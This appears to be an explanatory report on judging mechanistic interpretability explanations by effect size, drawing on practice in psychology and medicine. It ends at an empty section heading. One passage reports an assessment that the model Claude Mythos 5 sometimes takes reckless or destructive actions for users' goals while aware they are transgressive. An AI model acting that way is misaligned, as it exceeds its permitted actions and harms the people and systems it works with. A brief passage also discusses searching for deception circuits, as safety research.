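# Effect size as a criterion for judging mechanistic explanations of neural networks

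## What effect size means for an explanation of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers change one internal part of a network, observe the effect on the output, and use many such experiments to explain which parts do what. An effect size is a number that measures how large a difference or relationship is, as distinct from whether it exists or what direction it has. Psychologists and medical researchers report effect sizes because a treatment can have an effect that is too small to matter. Similarly, one part of a language model can influence the model's answer to a question without explaining that answer. Whether the part explains the answer depends largely on how strong its influence is and how much of the behaviour comes from elsewhere.

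### Components, activations and logits

Most of this work concerns transformer language models. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the lists. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls the list at a given layer and token position an activation. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position separately. In this reference, a component is any internal part that a researcher can intervene on, whether a head, a layer, a single neuron, or a direction in the space of possible activations.

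Heads and perceptrons add their results to a running total, the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that the total at any layer equals the initial input plus everything earlier components have added. It therefore makes sense to ask how much one component contributed.

After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers often measure the logit difference, which is the logit for one answer minus the logit for a rival. If only those two answers are possible, the probability of the favoured one is 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the logit difference. A difference of 2, for example, gives 88.1%. The curve flattens as the probability approaches 100%, so the effect of a given change in Δ depends on its starting value.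 Adding 0.5 to a difference of 0 raises the probability from 50% to 62%, while adding 0.5 to a difference of 6 raises it from 99.75% to 99.85%.

A mechanistic explanation is a claim that particular components, connected in a particular way, produce a particular behaviour. The components and their connections are called a circuit. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads let a model continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C A B it predicts C. One head copies information about each token to the position after it. A later head uses that information to find C, the token that followed B the last time. This causal explanation already involves a judgement about effect size, because it implies that disabling either head would damage the behaviour and that disabling most other heads would not damage it much.

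### Three ways of intervening

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from an unrelated input. If the behaviour then weakens, it depended on that component, at least for the inputs the researcher tried.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards Paris, the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

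Steering adds a chosen direction d, scaled by a strength α, to the model's activation a. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes this as a ← a + αd. Barez and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient objects. The researcher gets a steering direction by taking the average difference between the model's activations on statements that hold firm and on statements that give in. Adding that direction while the model writes makes it less likely to back down.

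Patching and ablation can give different effect sizes for the same component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this for a simplified network, using a form of ablation that edits the network's weights. In that network, patching changes the output in proportion to the difference between the component's values on the two inputs, while ablation changes it in proportion to the component's whole value on one input. A component with the same high value on both inputs therefore has a patching effect of zero and a large ablation effect, and both measurements are correct.

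### Direction, significance and size

Each of these interventions yields a number for every input. Barez and colleagues define the intervention effect on an input as the model's normal score on some measure of the behaviour, minus its score when the researcher replaces the component's activation. The figure in a paper's abstract is usually the average over many inputs.

A statement about that average can report its direction, statistical significance and size. Direction is whether the behaviour weakened, as the explanation predicted, or strengthened. Statistical significance is normally reported with a p-value. *The ASA Statement on p-Values: Context, Process, and Purpose* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, informally describes a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.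 The model usually assumes that there is no effect. Size is how far the behaviour moved.

A hypothetical example shows how the three differ. A researcher records the logit difference between the right and wrong answers on 10,000 prompts, with and without ablating an attention head. The ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.02 on average, and the change has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts.

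The standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, or 0.5/100 = 0.005. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the test statistic t = 0.02/0.005 = 4. If the head had no average effect, a value that far from zero would turn up about six times in 100,000 experiments. So the effect is in the predicted direction and highly significant. But where the model faces a two-way choice at a logit difference of 2, the probability of the right answer falls only from 88.1% to 87.9%, a change of roughly two answers in a thousand.

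The simplest measure of effect size here is the raw difference, 0.02 logits. It keeps the units of the original measurement, so it is useful mainly to readers who know how much a change of one logit matters.

A standardised effect divides the difference by a measure of spread, so that readers can compare results from different scales. The best known is Cohen's d. For two separate groups,

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation.

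In the example the same prompts appear in both conditions, and for paired data of this kind Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a primer for psychologists, gives a different version:

d_z = mean of the differences / standard deviation of the differences = t/√n.

That comes to 0.02/0.5, or equally 4/100, which is 0.04. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small.

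The paired version can be very large even when the change is small. Suppose the ablation lowered the logit difference by the same average of 0.02, but the change had a standard deviation of only 0.005 across prompts. Then d_z would be 4, which is huge by the standards of psychology, but the model's choice would still move only from 88.1% to 87.9%. The paired effect size depends as much on how consistent a change is as on how big it is, so papers need to report the raw difference beside it. They also need to state which version they used. Lakens takes two sets of scores with averages of 7.7 and 8.7 and computes partial eta squared, a related measure based on the share of variance explained. It is 0.26 if the scores belong to different people and 0.71 if they belong to the same people measured twice.

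A confidence interval gives a range for the true average. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and with a large sample it extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For the ablated head, it runs from 0.010 to 0.030. This is more informative than the p-value because it rules out both zero and anything much above 0.03, so the researcher knows quite precisely that the head's average effect is tiny. Reports of interpretability experiments usually omit the interval. Asiaee (2026) observes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that researchers tend to summarise patching and ablation results with a single estimate, even when they watched the results come in or adapted the evaluation as they went.

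### Why significance is cheap

Rearranging the formula for d_z gives t = d_z × √n, so t grows with the number of prompts even when the head's effect size stays the same. If d_z is 0.04, t is 0.4 with 100 prompts, well below the conventional threshold for significance. With 2,500 prompts t is 2, just past the threshold, and with a million it is 40. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives a similar example with two groups whose averages are 10 and 12 and whose standard deviations are both 5. The p-value is 0.65 with three observations per group and 0.000001 with 300 per group.

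In most of psychology and medicine, adding observations costs money because someone has to recruit each participant. A study of forty people can detect a very small effect only by luck, so a significant result in a small study at least hints at a sizeable estimate. An interpretability researcher, however, can fill a sentence template with names and places and generate 10,000 prompts in a morning, enough for very small effects to reach significance. For this reason, *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a system for evaluating language models on test sets that ran to 100,000 examples in its experiments, reports Cohen's d alongside p-values. Wasserstein and Lazar state the general principle that, with enough data or precise enough measurements, even a minute effect can have a low p-value.

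Components write to a shared total that later layers take as input, so replacing almost any activation will shift the logits by some amount. The average shift is unlikely to be exactly zero, so a test against zero will reject that hypothesis given enough prompts. *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, which deals with medical databases, describes the key question as moving from "can we find it?" to "is it worth finding?"

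Significance tests are still useful. An average effect of half a logit on twenty hand-written prompts might well be noise, and a test helps guard against mistaking it for a real effect. Tests are much less useful for this when there are many prompts.

### Three meanings of size

Even when distinguished from significance, "size" in this field can mean how much a component changes the output, what share of the behaviour an explanation accounts for, or how consistent the effect is across inputs. People often conflate these, but an effect can be large in one sense and very small in another.

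Removing any one component may change the output only slightly even when the explanation as a whole accounts for a large share of the behaviour. *Criterion E4*, a page of the Mechanistic Validity project, which proposes standards for interpretability claims, considers a head that supplies 3% of a logit difference while another supplies 60%. The 3% head is strictly necessary, since removing it does some harm, but calling it a core member of the circuit would be an overclaim. The page sets a threshold of at least 10% for including a component in the main claim. By that standard, the ablated head in the worked example, at 1% of a logit difference of 2, is a minor contributor. But according to the same page, a circuit may reproduce 87% of a behaviour through many components that each contribute little.

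The project itself does not consistently distinguish the two. On the *Criterion E4* page, "recovery fraction" refers to one component's share of the logit difference. In the project's formal specification, *External Validity*, the same criterion requires a recovery fraction of at least 0.70. That threshold comes from the test of how well a whole circuit reproduces the behaviour, and hardly any single head would meet it.

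Researchers use measures such as faithfulness and loss recovered to estimate how much of a network's behavior an explanation accounts for, but have not settled on a standard. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, finds no consensus on how to tell whether an interpretation is complete, and suggests defining the "variance explained" by a circuit, by analogy with R² in regression.

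An average effect size does not show how consistent the effect is across inputs. If ablating one head lowers the logit difference by 0.2 on every prompt, and ablating another lowers it by 2 on one prompt in ten and does nothing on the rest, the two heads have the same average effect. But an explanation based on the second head would be right for a tenth of the prompts and wrong or inapplicable for the others. Barez and colleagues propose reporting coverage, the fraction of inputs on which the effect exceeds a minimum the researcher considers meaningful. They also propose checking whether the effect stays the same when the researcher rewords an input without changing its meaning.

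High coverage doesn't show that a head reliably supports the right answer, because its formula ignores the sign of the effect. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, if the changes follow a bell curve and the minimum is 0.1 logits, coverage is 84%. Yet ablating the head lowers the logit difference on about 52% of prompts and raises it on about 48%.

### Size as a test of an explanation

This report is about whether researchers should judge a mechanistic explanation by how large a change its components produce and how much of the behaviour it accounts for, as well as by direction and significance. Researchers already use effect size when building explanations. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes ACDC, an automated method that searches for circuits by deleting connections whose patching changes the score by less than a set threshold. Judging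 finished explanations is less systematic. Bugaud argues in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* that the field makes causal claims without a standardised statistical framework for validating them, and proposes one that includes reporting effect sizes.

There are reasons to hesitate before setting a threshold for effect size. Small effects can have serious consequences; Lakens mentions an intervention that reliably reduces suicide rates with a d of only 0.1. A large effect may also not be evidence for an explanation, because disrupting a network hard enough will change its behaviour whether or not the explanation is right. *Size-Matched Nulls* attempts to measure how much of an effect any equally large disturbance in the same place would have produced.

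Effect size matters in practice because developers now use interpretability as evidence about safety. In its June 2026 assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. Readers would want to know how strongly the internal signs of awareness affect the model's behaviour, and in what share of cases they appear. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable single estimates can lead to unjustified confidence in a model's safety, at a time when people propose these methods for audits and regulatory compliance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, raises a similar worry about steering. It argues that moving behaviour in the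 desired direction is not enough for a safety claim, because the intervention may suppress the visible symptom without changing the underlying computation.

Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that reports finding no deception circuit in a model after analyzing only 30% of the model's computations. The circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend that such a team state its coverage and narrow its claim to match, for example by reporting that it found no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores.

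## How psychology and medicine judge the size of an effect

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists and medical researchers could publish a p-value without saying how big the effect was. Journals in both fields now expect an effect size for every main result, usually with a confidence interval. Deciding whether an effect is large enough to matter has proved harder than getting researchers to report its size.

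### Cohen's benchmarks

The best-known labels for effect sizes come from Jacob Cohen, a psychologist at New York University who wanted his colleagues to run larger studies. He was concerned about statistical power, the probability that a study will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. In *Things I Have Learned (So Far)*, Cohen (1990) recalls going through the 1960 volume of a major psychology journal and finding that the median power to detect a medium-sized effect was 0.46, slightly worse than even odds.

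To calculate power, a researcher has to assume an effect size, and most psychologists did not know what to assume. Cohen therefore proposed conventional values for small, medium and large effects. These are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for d, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the correlation coefficient r, which measures how closely two quantities go together on a scale from −1 to 1. Cohen (1992) writes in *A Power Primer* that he meant a medium effect to be "visible to the naked eye of a careful observer". He set small effects to be noticeably smaller than medium but not trivial, and large effects to be as far above medium as small ones are below it. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15, a medium difference is 7.5 points. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups needs 393 people per group if the effect is small, 64 if it is medium and 26 if it is large.

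The labels began as inputs to a sample-size calculation, but psychologists later used them to judge finished results. Cohen admitted that he had set the values subjectively. According to Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, he recommended them only where nothing better was available, and later told friends he regretted suggesting them at all. His values for d and r also don't quite match. With two groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so a large d of 0.8 is an r of 0.37, which is closer to Cohen's medium correlation than to his large one.

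Cohen still called effect sizes the primary product of research. His 1990 paper describes a newspaper report of a significant link between height and test scores in nearly 14,000 children. He calculated that in a sample that large, an r of only 0.0278 would be significant at p < 0.001. If the link were causal and that weak, raising a child's IQ from 100 to 130 would take enough growth hormone to make the child 14 feet taller. When he looked up the study, he found a correlation of about 0.11, which reduced the figure to three and a half feet. The calculation is persuasive because it converts r, which few readers have any feeling for, into a familiar unit.

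### What psychologists have to report

Many psychology journals follow the publication manual of the American Psychological Association. Funder and Ozer quote the 2010 edition, which describes reporting an effect size as "almost always necessary". Under the association's 2018 reporting standards for quantitative research, researchers should report an effect size and a confidence interval for each statistical test, where possible.

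Funder and Ozer complain that authors often put the effect size in brackets beside the p-value and never mention it again. They quote a prominent social psychologist who is "not at all concerned about the effect size", because the theories this person tests predict only the direction of an effect. Such a theory might predict that people in a good mood process less information than people in a bad one, but not how much less. Many mechanistic explanations similarly predict that ablating a component will weaken a behaviour, but not by how much.

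Funder and Ozer reply that anyone who uses a p-value threshold is already using an effect size threshold. With 60 people in two equal groups, a result reaches p < 0.05 only if r is at least about 0.25. (The accepted draft of their paper gives 0.304, apparently by mistake.) A researcher who cares only about direction therefore still discards small effects, and the cut-off depends on the sample size.

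Discover's *Are Effect Sizes in Psychology Meaningless?* describes a more serious defence of ignoring size, made by Broers. It concerns two experiments that measured how much people appreciated something, one on a 5-point scale and the other on a 20-point scale, with no apparent reason for either choice. If the theory predicts only which group will score higher, and the scale is arbitrary, the size of the difference has no meaning outside that particular design. Broers would have psychologists concentrate on showing that the predicted difference exists. This seems right about a good deal of psychology, but the argument is weaker when the units are meaningful in themselves, as they are for deaths or the probability of a correct answer.

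### Comparing an effect with familiar ones

Funder and Ozer think that calling an effect "small" or "large" means nothing without saying what it is compared with or for what purpose it is being judged. They suggest comparing a new result with effects that readers already understand. The correlation between taking an antihistamine and getting relief from a runny nose is about 0.11, and the correlation between taking ibuprofen or a similar drug and getting relief from pain is 0.14. The correlation between sex and weight is 0.26, with men weighing more, and the correlation between height and weight in American adults is 0.44. The difference in height between men and women is equivalent to a correlation of 0.67.

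Researchers can also compare a result with the rest of the literature. One review that Funder and Ozer cite covered 708 correlations from meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. The average was 0.19, and only a quarter exceeded 0.29. By Cohen's standards, a typical finding in these fields is well below medium. Funder and Ozer propose more generous labels, "somewhat tongue-in-cheek", and apply them only to reliably estimated effects.

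| Label | Cohen, d | Cohen, r | Funder and Ozer, r | The same r as a d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | – | – | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Small | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Very large | – | – | 0.40 or more | 0.87 or more |

Funder and Ozer suspect that most "very large" effects in psychology are gross overestimates. Their example is a famous pair of experiments, with 30 people in each, in which unscrambling words associated with old age made people walk more slowly. The effects work out to r = 0.48 and r = 0.38, which would mean that unscrambling those words is about as strongly related to walking speed as height is to weight. The original article did not report these figures, and later attempts to replicate the result mostly failed. Comparing the effects with familiar ones might have raised suspicions sooner.

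Their second question, about purpose, requires looking at an effect's consequences. One way to show these is the binomial effect size display, which turns the correlation r into a table of successes and failures. If half of 200 patients receive a treatment, and half of all the patients recover, the number of recoveries among the 100 treated patients is 50 + 100r/2. When r is 0.30, the treated group has 65 recoveries and the untreated group has 35. That sounds much more impressive than the usual remark that a correlation of 0.30 explains "only 9% of the variance", a figure obtained by squaring r.

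Funder and Ozer consider squaring a correlation misleading, and illustrate why with a borrowed coin game. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The dime matters twice as much to the winnings as the nickel because it is worth ten cents rather than five. The coins' correlations with the total payoff, 0.894 for the dime and 0.447 for the nickel, preserve that ratio. Squared, they become 80% and 20%, and the dime appears to matter four times as much. The same distortion affects the variance explained by a circuit when it is defined by analogy with R².

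Small effects can also add up. The psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that the correlation between a baseball player's batting skill and the result of a single turn at bat is about 0.056. But a regular player bats about 550 times in a season, and over that many turns the gap between a good hitter and a poor one can decide where a team finishes and is worth millions of dollars in salary. Funder and Ozer argue that many psychological effects accumulate in the same way. If being agreeable makes each social encounter slightly more likely to go well, at r = 0.05, a student with 20 encounters a day will have 550 of them in under a month.

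### Are small effects indispensable?

Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022), in *Small Effects*, go further and call small effects the indispensable foundation for a cumulative psychological science. They start from genetics, where a complex trait usually reflects many genes that each contribute very little. If complex psychological phenomena also have many causes, any single cause will probably have a small effect, and the small effects in the literature are the ones most likely to be real. A publishing culture that demands large effects then encourages researchers to inflate their results and keeps modest findings with explanatory value from being published. Like Funder and Ozer, they also argue that small effects can matter substantially over time or across a large population.

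Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, dispute each step. Geneticists have a finite list of genes that they can measure quickly and accurately, but psychologists have no list of everything that might influence behaviour, and their scales are often too coarse to pick up small effects reliably. In a large enough data set, nearly everything also correlates slightly with nearly everything else. Psychologists call this background correlation "crud", and in some areas it may be as high as r = 0.10. A small effect could therefore be one of many real causes or just crud, and we can't tell which from its size alone. Transformer components raise a similar difficulty because they all add to the same running total.

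Primbs and colleagues also think Götz and colleagues have the publishing incentives backwards. Journals select for statistical significance, and in a small study only a large estimate can be significant. This selection inflates published effects, and Primbs and colleagues find no evidence that editors demand large effects for their own sake.

Defenders of small effects often point out that the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack is only 0.03, yet it represents 85 fewer attacks among roughly 11,000 people. Primbs and colleagues answer with an analogy to bulletproof vests. A vest makes a big difference to the chance of dying among people who get shot, but the correlation between wearing one and surviving is tiny across the whole population, because most people will never be shot. The aspirin correlation is similarly low because most of the people taking aspirin were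 never going to have a heart attack. By contrast, a psychologist testing a treatment for depression usually recruits people who are depressed, so a small correlation in that study can't be explained by most participants having nothing to gain.

In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues distinguish the effect size observed in a study from the one to expect where the finding is applied. Repetition and knock-on effects can make the applied effect larger. Election messages on Facebook, for example, changed the voting behaviour of recipients' close friends as well as of the recipients. But the effect can also shrink as people get used to things, resist attempts to influence them, or drift back to their usual level of happiness. Marriage programmes in the United States were designed from research on middle-class couples. When officials tried them on poorer couples, they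 had a positive effect at one site, no effect at six and a negative effect at another. Anvari and colleagues want anyone who claims that an effect is important to name the mechanisms that would amplify it and explain why the opposing ones won't cancel it out. They ask the same of anyone who claims that an effect is unimportant.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Funder and Ozer warn that some effects fade with repetition, and neither reply treats small effects as worthless. They disagree about the burden of proof, and the critics have some evidence that a general defence of small effects invites misuse. When Anvari and colleagues checked in February 2022, 31 of the 48 works citing Götz and colleagues did so to justify the importance of some effect, and none of the 48 considered any argument against its importance. The point about many causes still holds, because if a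 behaviour really has a hundred causes of similar strength, a rule that accepts only large effects will reject all of them.

### Absolute and relative risk

Medical researchers often study outcomes that either happen or don't, such as death or a stroke, and they can express the same result in several ways. For example, if a drug reduces the five-year risk of a stroke from 2% to 1%, then 10 out of every 1,000 people who take it have a stroke in that time, instead of 20.

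If a drug lowers the risk of stroke from 2% to 1%, the relative risk is 1%/2% = 0.5, so the relative risk reduction is 50%. The absolute risk reduction is 2% − 1%, or one percentage point. The number needed to treat is the number of people who must take the drug for one of them to benefit. It is the reciprocal of the absolute risk reduction, 1/0.01 = 100. Of those 100 people, 98 would have avoided a stroke anyway, one has a stroke despite the drug, and one avoids a stroke because of it.

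An advertisement would probably emphasize the 50% relative reduction. That figure could describe a drug that lowers a risk from 40% to 20%, where the number needed to treat is 5, or one that lowers it from 0.02% to 0.01%, where it is 10,000. A patient needs to know the starting risk to tell which. The number needed to treat also makes it easy to compare benefits with harms. If one person in 20 suffers a bad side effect from the stroke drug, treating 100 people prevents one stroke and causes five bad side effects.

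Funder and Ozer take an example from the fact boxes that the Harding Center for Risk Literacy publishes for patients. Among 100 people with acute bronchitis who receive no treatment or a placebo, 51 still have a cough after 14 days, compared with 32 out of 100 who take an antibiotic. That is one fewer person with a cough for about every five treated. But 23 people in the antibiotic group feel ill in other ways, such as nausea, compared with 19 in the other group, which is about one more person for every 25 treated.

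The stroke example also shows why correlations in medicine look so small. With equal groups, a fall from 2% to 1% corresponds to an r of about 0.04, which is "very small" even on Funder and Ozer's generous scale. A fall from 40% to 20% is the same relative reduction but gives an r of 0.22. The correlation shrinks when the outcome is rare, as in the bulletproof vest example. The binomial display instead overstates the difference in the stroke example. It assumes that half of all patients have the good outcome, so it shows an r of 0.04 as success rates of 52% and 48%, a gap of four percentage points when the true gap is one.

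### What CONSORT 2025 requires

Trial reports used to leave out much of what readers needed. A group of researchers and journal editors responded in 1996 with the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT), a checklist of what a report should include, and revised it in 2001 and 2010. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items. More than 300 people commented on the draft, including statisticians, clinicians, editors and patient representatives.

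Item 26 requires authors to report the result in each group for every primary and secondary outcome, along with the estimated effect size and its precision, for example as a 95% confidence interval. They must also state how many participants they analysed and how many had data available. For yes-or-no outcomes, they must report both the absolute and the relative effect.

The accompanying guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, gives the reasons. Both clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate a benefit when they see only the relative risk, while the absolute difference depends on how common the outcome is and so carries over less well to other populations. One of the guide's model tables comes from a trial that compared early with delayed treatment of premature babies. Death or continued dependence on oxygen occurred in 31.9% of the early group and 38.2% of the delayed group.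 The risk ratio was 0.84 (interval 0.75 to 0.93), and the absolute difference was 6.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 9.9). By the formula above, doctors would need to treat about 16 babies early to prevent one bad outcome (interval 10 to 37).

The guide also advises against reporting results solely as p-values, because intervals are most valuable when a result is not significant. Another of its examples is a trial of an exercise programme for people recovering from surgery, which measured arm disability. At six months, the unadjusted difference between the groups was 2.8 points in favour of exercise, with an interval from −1.8 to 7.3. This difference was not significant, but the data were compatible with a benefit of seven points, which is about what the researchers found at twelve months. A reader who saw only "not significant" might have concluded that the programme had failed.

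Journals that endorse CONSORT publish fuller reports. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials, in which trials from endorsing journals had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items. They note that this doesn't prove the checklist was the cause, since careful journals may be more likely to endorse it.

### The minimal important difference

A drop of nine points on a questionnaire is harder to interpret than a drop in deaths. Medical researchers therefore try to establish the minimal important difference, the smallest change in a score that patients would notice and consider worthwhile. They often ask patients whether they feel the same, a little better or much better, and then take the average change in score among those who answer "a little better" as the minimal important difference.

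Researchers use this figure to plan trials. Under CONSORT, authors have to explain how they chose their sample size, including the difference they aimed to detect and why. One trial in the guide measured physical activity with a motion sensor and aimed to detect a difference of 2.1 milligravity units. Few readers would know how large that is, so the researchers explained that it equals about 30 minutes of extra walking a day at a pace between light and moderate.

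A hip trial in the same guide shows why the threshold should be in the original units. The researchers set the minimal important difference at 9 points on a scale of daily activities and expected a standard deviation of 14, which made the target d = 9/14 = 0.64. Partway through, they found that the standard deviation was 18, which lowered the d for the same 9 points to 0.50. A 9-point difference still meant the same to patients, but the trial needed more of them, so the researchers raised the recruitment target from 120 to 214.

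### The antidepressant debate

Antidepressants are the best-known case in which researchers agree on the size of an effect but disagree about whether it matters. Trials usually measure symptoms on the Hamilton scale, on which a clinician rates a patient from 0 to 52. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* (Kirsch et al., 2008) pooled 35 trials that drug companies had submitted to the American regulator. Patients improved by 9.6 points on the drugs and by 7.8 points on placebo, a difference of 1.8 points, or a standardised effect of 0.32. Cipriani et al. (2018) combined 522 trials of 21 antidepressants, with 116,477 participants in total, and found a standardised effect of 0.30.

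With an effect of 0.30, a randomly chosen patient on the drug does better than a randomly chosen patient on placebo about 58% of the time. Cipriani and colleagues emphasised that all 21 drugs beat placebo, while Kirsch and colleagues emphasised that the difference fell short of the threshold for clinical significance then used by NICE, the body that writes treatment guidelines for England. That threshold was three points on the Hamilton scale or a standardised effect of 0.5, which Cohen called a medium effect.

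Moncrieff and Kirsch argued in 2015 that even a three-point threshold was too lenient. Patients whom clinicians rated as "minimally improved" had typically dropped about seven points on the Hamilton scale, so a difference of two points ought to be imperceptible. But the seven points are one patient's change over the course of treatment, whereas the 1.8 points are a difference between two group averages, which no patient experiences. Both groups had improved by more than seven points on average.

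An average can also hide very unequal benefits. Stone and colleagues (2022) analysed individual records from 232 trials with 73,388 participants. The drugs' average advantage was 1.75 points, similar to earlier estimates. But the statistical model that best fitted the data divided patients into groups with large, moderate and minimal responses, and 24.5% of patients on a drug had a large response, compared with 9.6% on placebo. By that model, about one patient in seven gets a substantial benefit that they would not have got from placebo, and many others get little or nothing. The result depends on the model, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Even so, it undermines the inference that patients don't notice a benefit because the average effect is too small to notice.

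### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

The minimal important difference is one kind of smallest effect of interest, the size below which an effect would not matter for the question at hand. The researcher has to choose this size before looking at the results. The choice can be based on patients' reports, and Primbs and colleagues suggest other bases, including the cost of the intervention and the size of other effects in the same setting.

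With such a threshold, a researcher can show that an effect is negligible. An ordinary significance test can't do this, because a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. An early solution, in Cohen's 1990 paper, is to collect enough data to have a 95% chance of detecting a trivial effect and, if the result is still not significant, to conclude that any effect is trivial at most. If a correlation of 0.10 counts as trivial, this takes almost 1,300 people. But with a very large sample, even a negligible effect will be significant, and then the researcher can't conclude that it is negligible.

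Equivalence testing avoids this, as the attention head from the earlier example can illustrate. Ablating the head lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.02 across 10,000 prompts, with a standard error of 0.005.

Suppose the researcher decides in advance on a margin of 0.1 logits. She judges that a smaller change in either direction doesn't matter, because at a starting difference of 2 it would alter the probability of the right answer by at most about one percentage point. She then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a true effect of −0.1 or lower and the other to reject a true effect of 0.1 or higher. The estimate is 24 standard errors above the lower margin and 16 below the upper one. Each test requires a distance of 1.645 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, so she rejects both possibilities and concludes that the head's average effect is smaller than her margin.

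An easier way to do two one-sided tests at the 5% level is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Here the interval runs from 0.012 to 0.028, well inside the margin of −0.1 to 0.1. It also excludes zero, so the effect is statistically significant as well as negligible.

With only 100 prompts and the same spread, the standard error would be 0.05 and the 90% interval would run from about −0.06 to just over 0.10. The effect would not be significant, because the interval includes zero, but the interval would also extend slightly past the margin. The researcher couldn't claim either that the head matters or that it doesn't, and would need more prompts. If the whole interval were above 0.1, she could claim that the effect was large enough to be of interest, which is a much stronger conclusion than that it differs from zero.

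Medical researchers use the same logic to test whether a cheaper or gentler treatment works as well as the standard one. Often they run a non-inferiority trial, which needs only one of the two tests because it aims only to rule out that the new treatment is worse by more than the margin. Hopewell and colleagues require authors to state whether a trial aimed to show superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority, since the same interval can meet one aim and fail another. The result also depends on the margin, and a researcher who chooses it after seeing the interval can make almost any effect count as equivalent to zero.

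### Fixed thresholds

Reporting norms in psychology and medicine have largely converged. Researchers should state the size of an effect, preferably in units that readers understand, give an interval around it, and justify any claim that it matters with something other than its p-value. Before they have the results, they should also decide what would count as a worthwhile effect.

Psychology and medicine differ over whether one threshold can serve for many questions. Cohen's labels apply to any d or r, whatever the researcher measured, and psychologists still use them despite having criticized them for years. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found that typical effects vary too much between branches of psychology and between study designs for any global benchmark to work. Primbs and colleagues argue that an effect can be small or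 large only within a particular context. Funder and Ozer would like to drop the labels altogether, but they supply new cut-offs because they doubt that people will stop using the labels.

Medical researchers set thresholds for particular outcomes, such as 9 points on one hip questionnaire. They have no general table like Cohen's that every treatment must satisfy, and CONSORT contains no minimum effect size. But they give their thresholds more authority than psychologists give Cohen's, because a minimal important difference can determine how many patients a trial recruits and whether a guideline recommends the drug. These thresholds can be disputed too, as three points on the Hamilton scale has been, but medical researchers can try to settle the dispute by asking patients what they noticed. Psychologists testing an abstract theory often have nobody to ask, which helps explain why they still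 use Cohen's numbers.

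## Measuring effects by activation patching

Interpretability researchers often put patching results on a scale where 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it completely restored the behaviour, though they have no benchmarks like Cohen's for what counts as a small or large effect. The scale makes it easy to compare components within one experiment, but it is much less reliable for comparing experiments, because the same number can represent a large change in one and a trivial change in another.

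### The three runs

A patching experiment, such as the earlier one with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, uses two prompts and three runs of the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, she gives it the Colosseum prompt and records the output.
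3. In the patched run, she repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one.

She scores each run by the logit difference between Paris and Rome, then repeats the third run for every component she wants to test. The recovered fraction is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores that the patch closes:

recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

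Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean run, −1.5 on the corrupted run and 1.0 on the patched run. The patch raised it by 2.5, and the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 5.0, so the recovered fraction is 0.5.

The result depends on the researcher's choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching finds only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while swapping an English prompt for its Italian translation shows where it handles the language. Both prompts in the landmark experiment are about locations, so a component that recognises a statement about a location would score 0, even if ablating it would do a lot of damage.

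### Total and indirect effects

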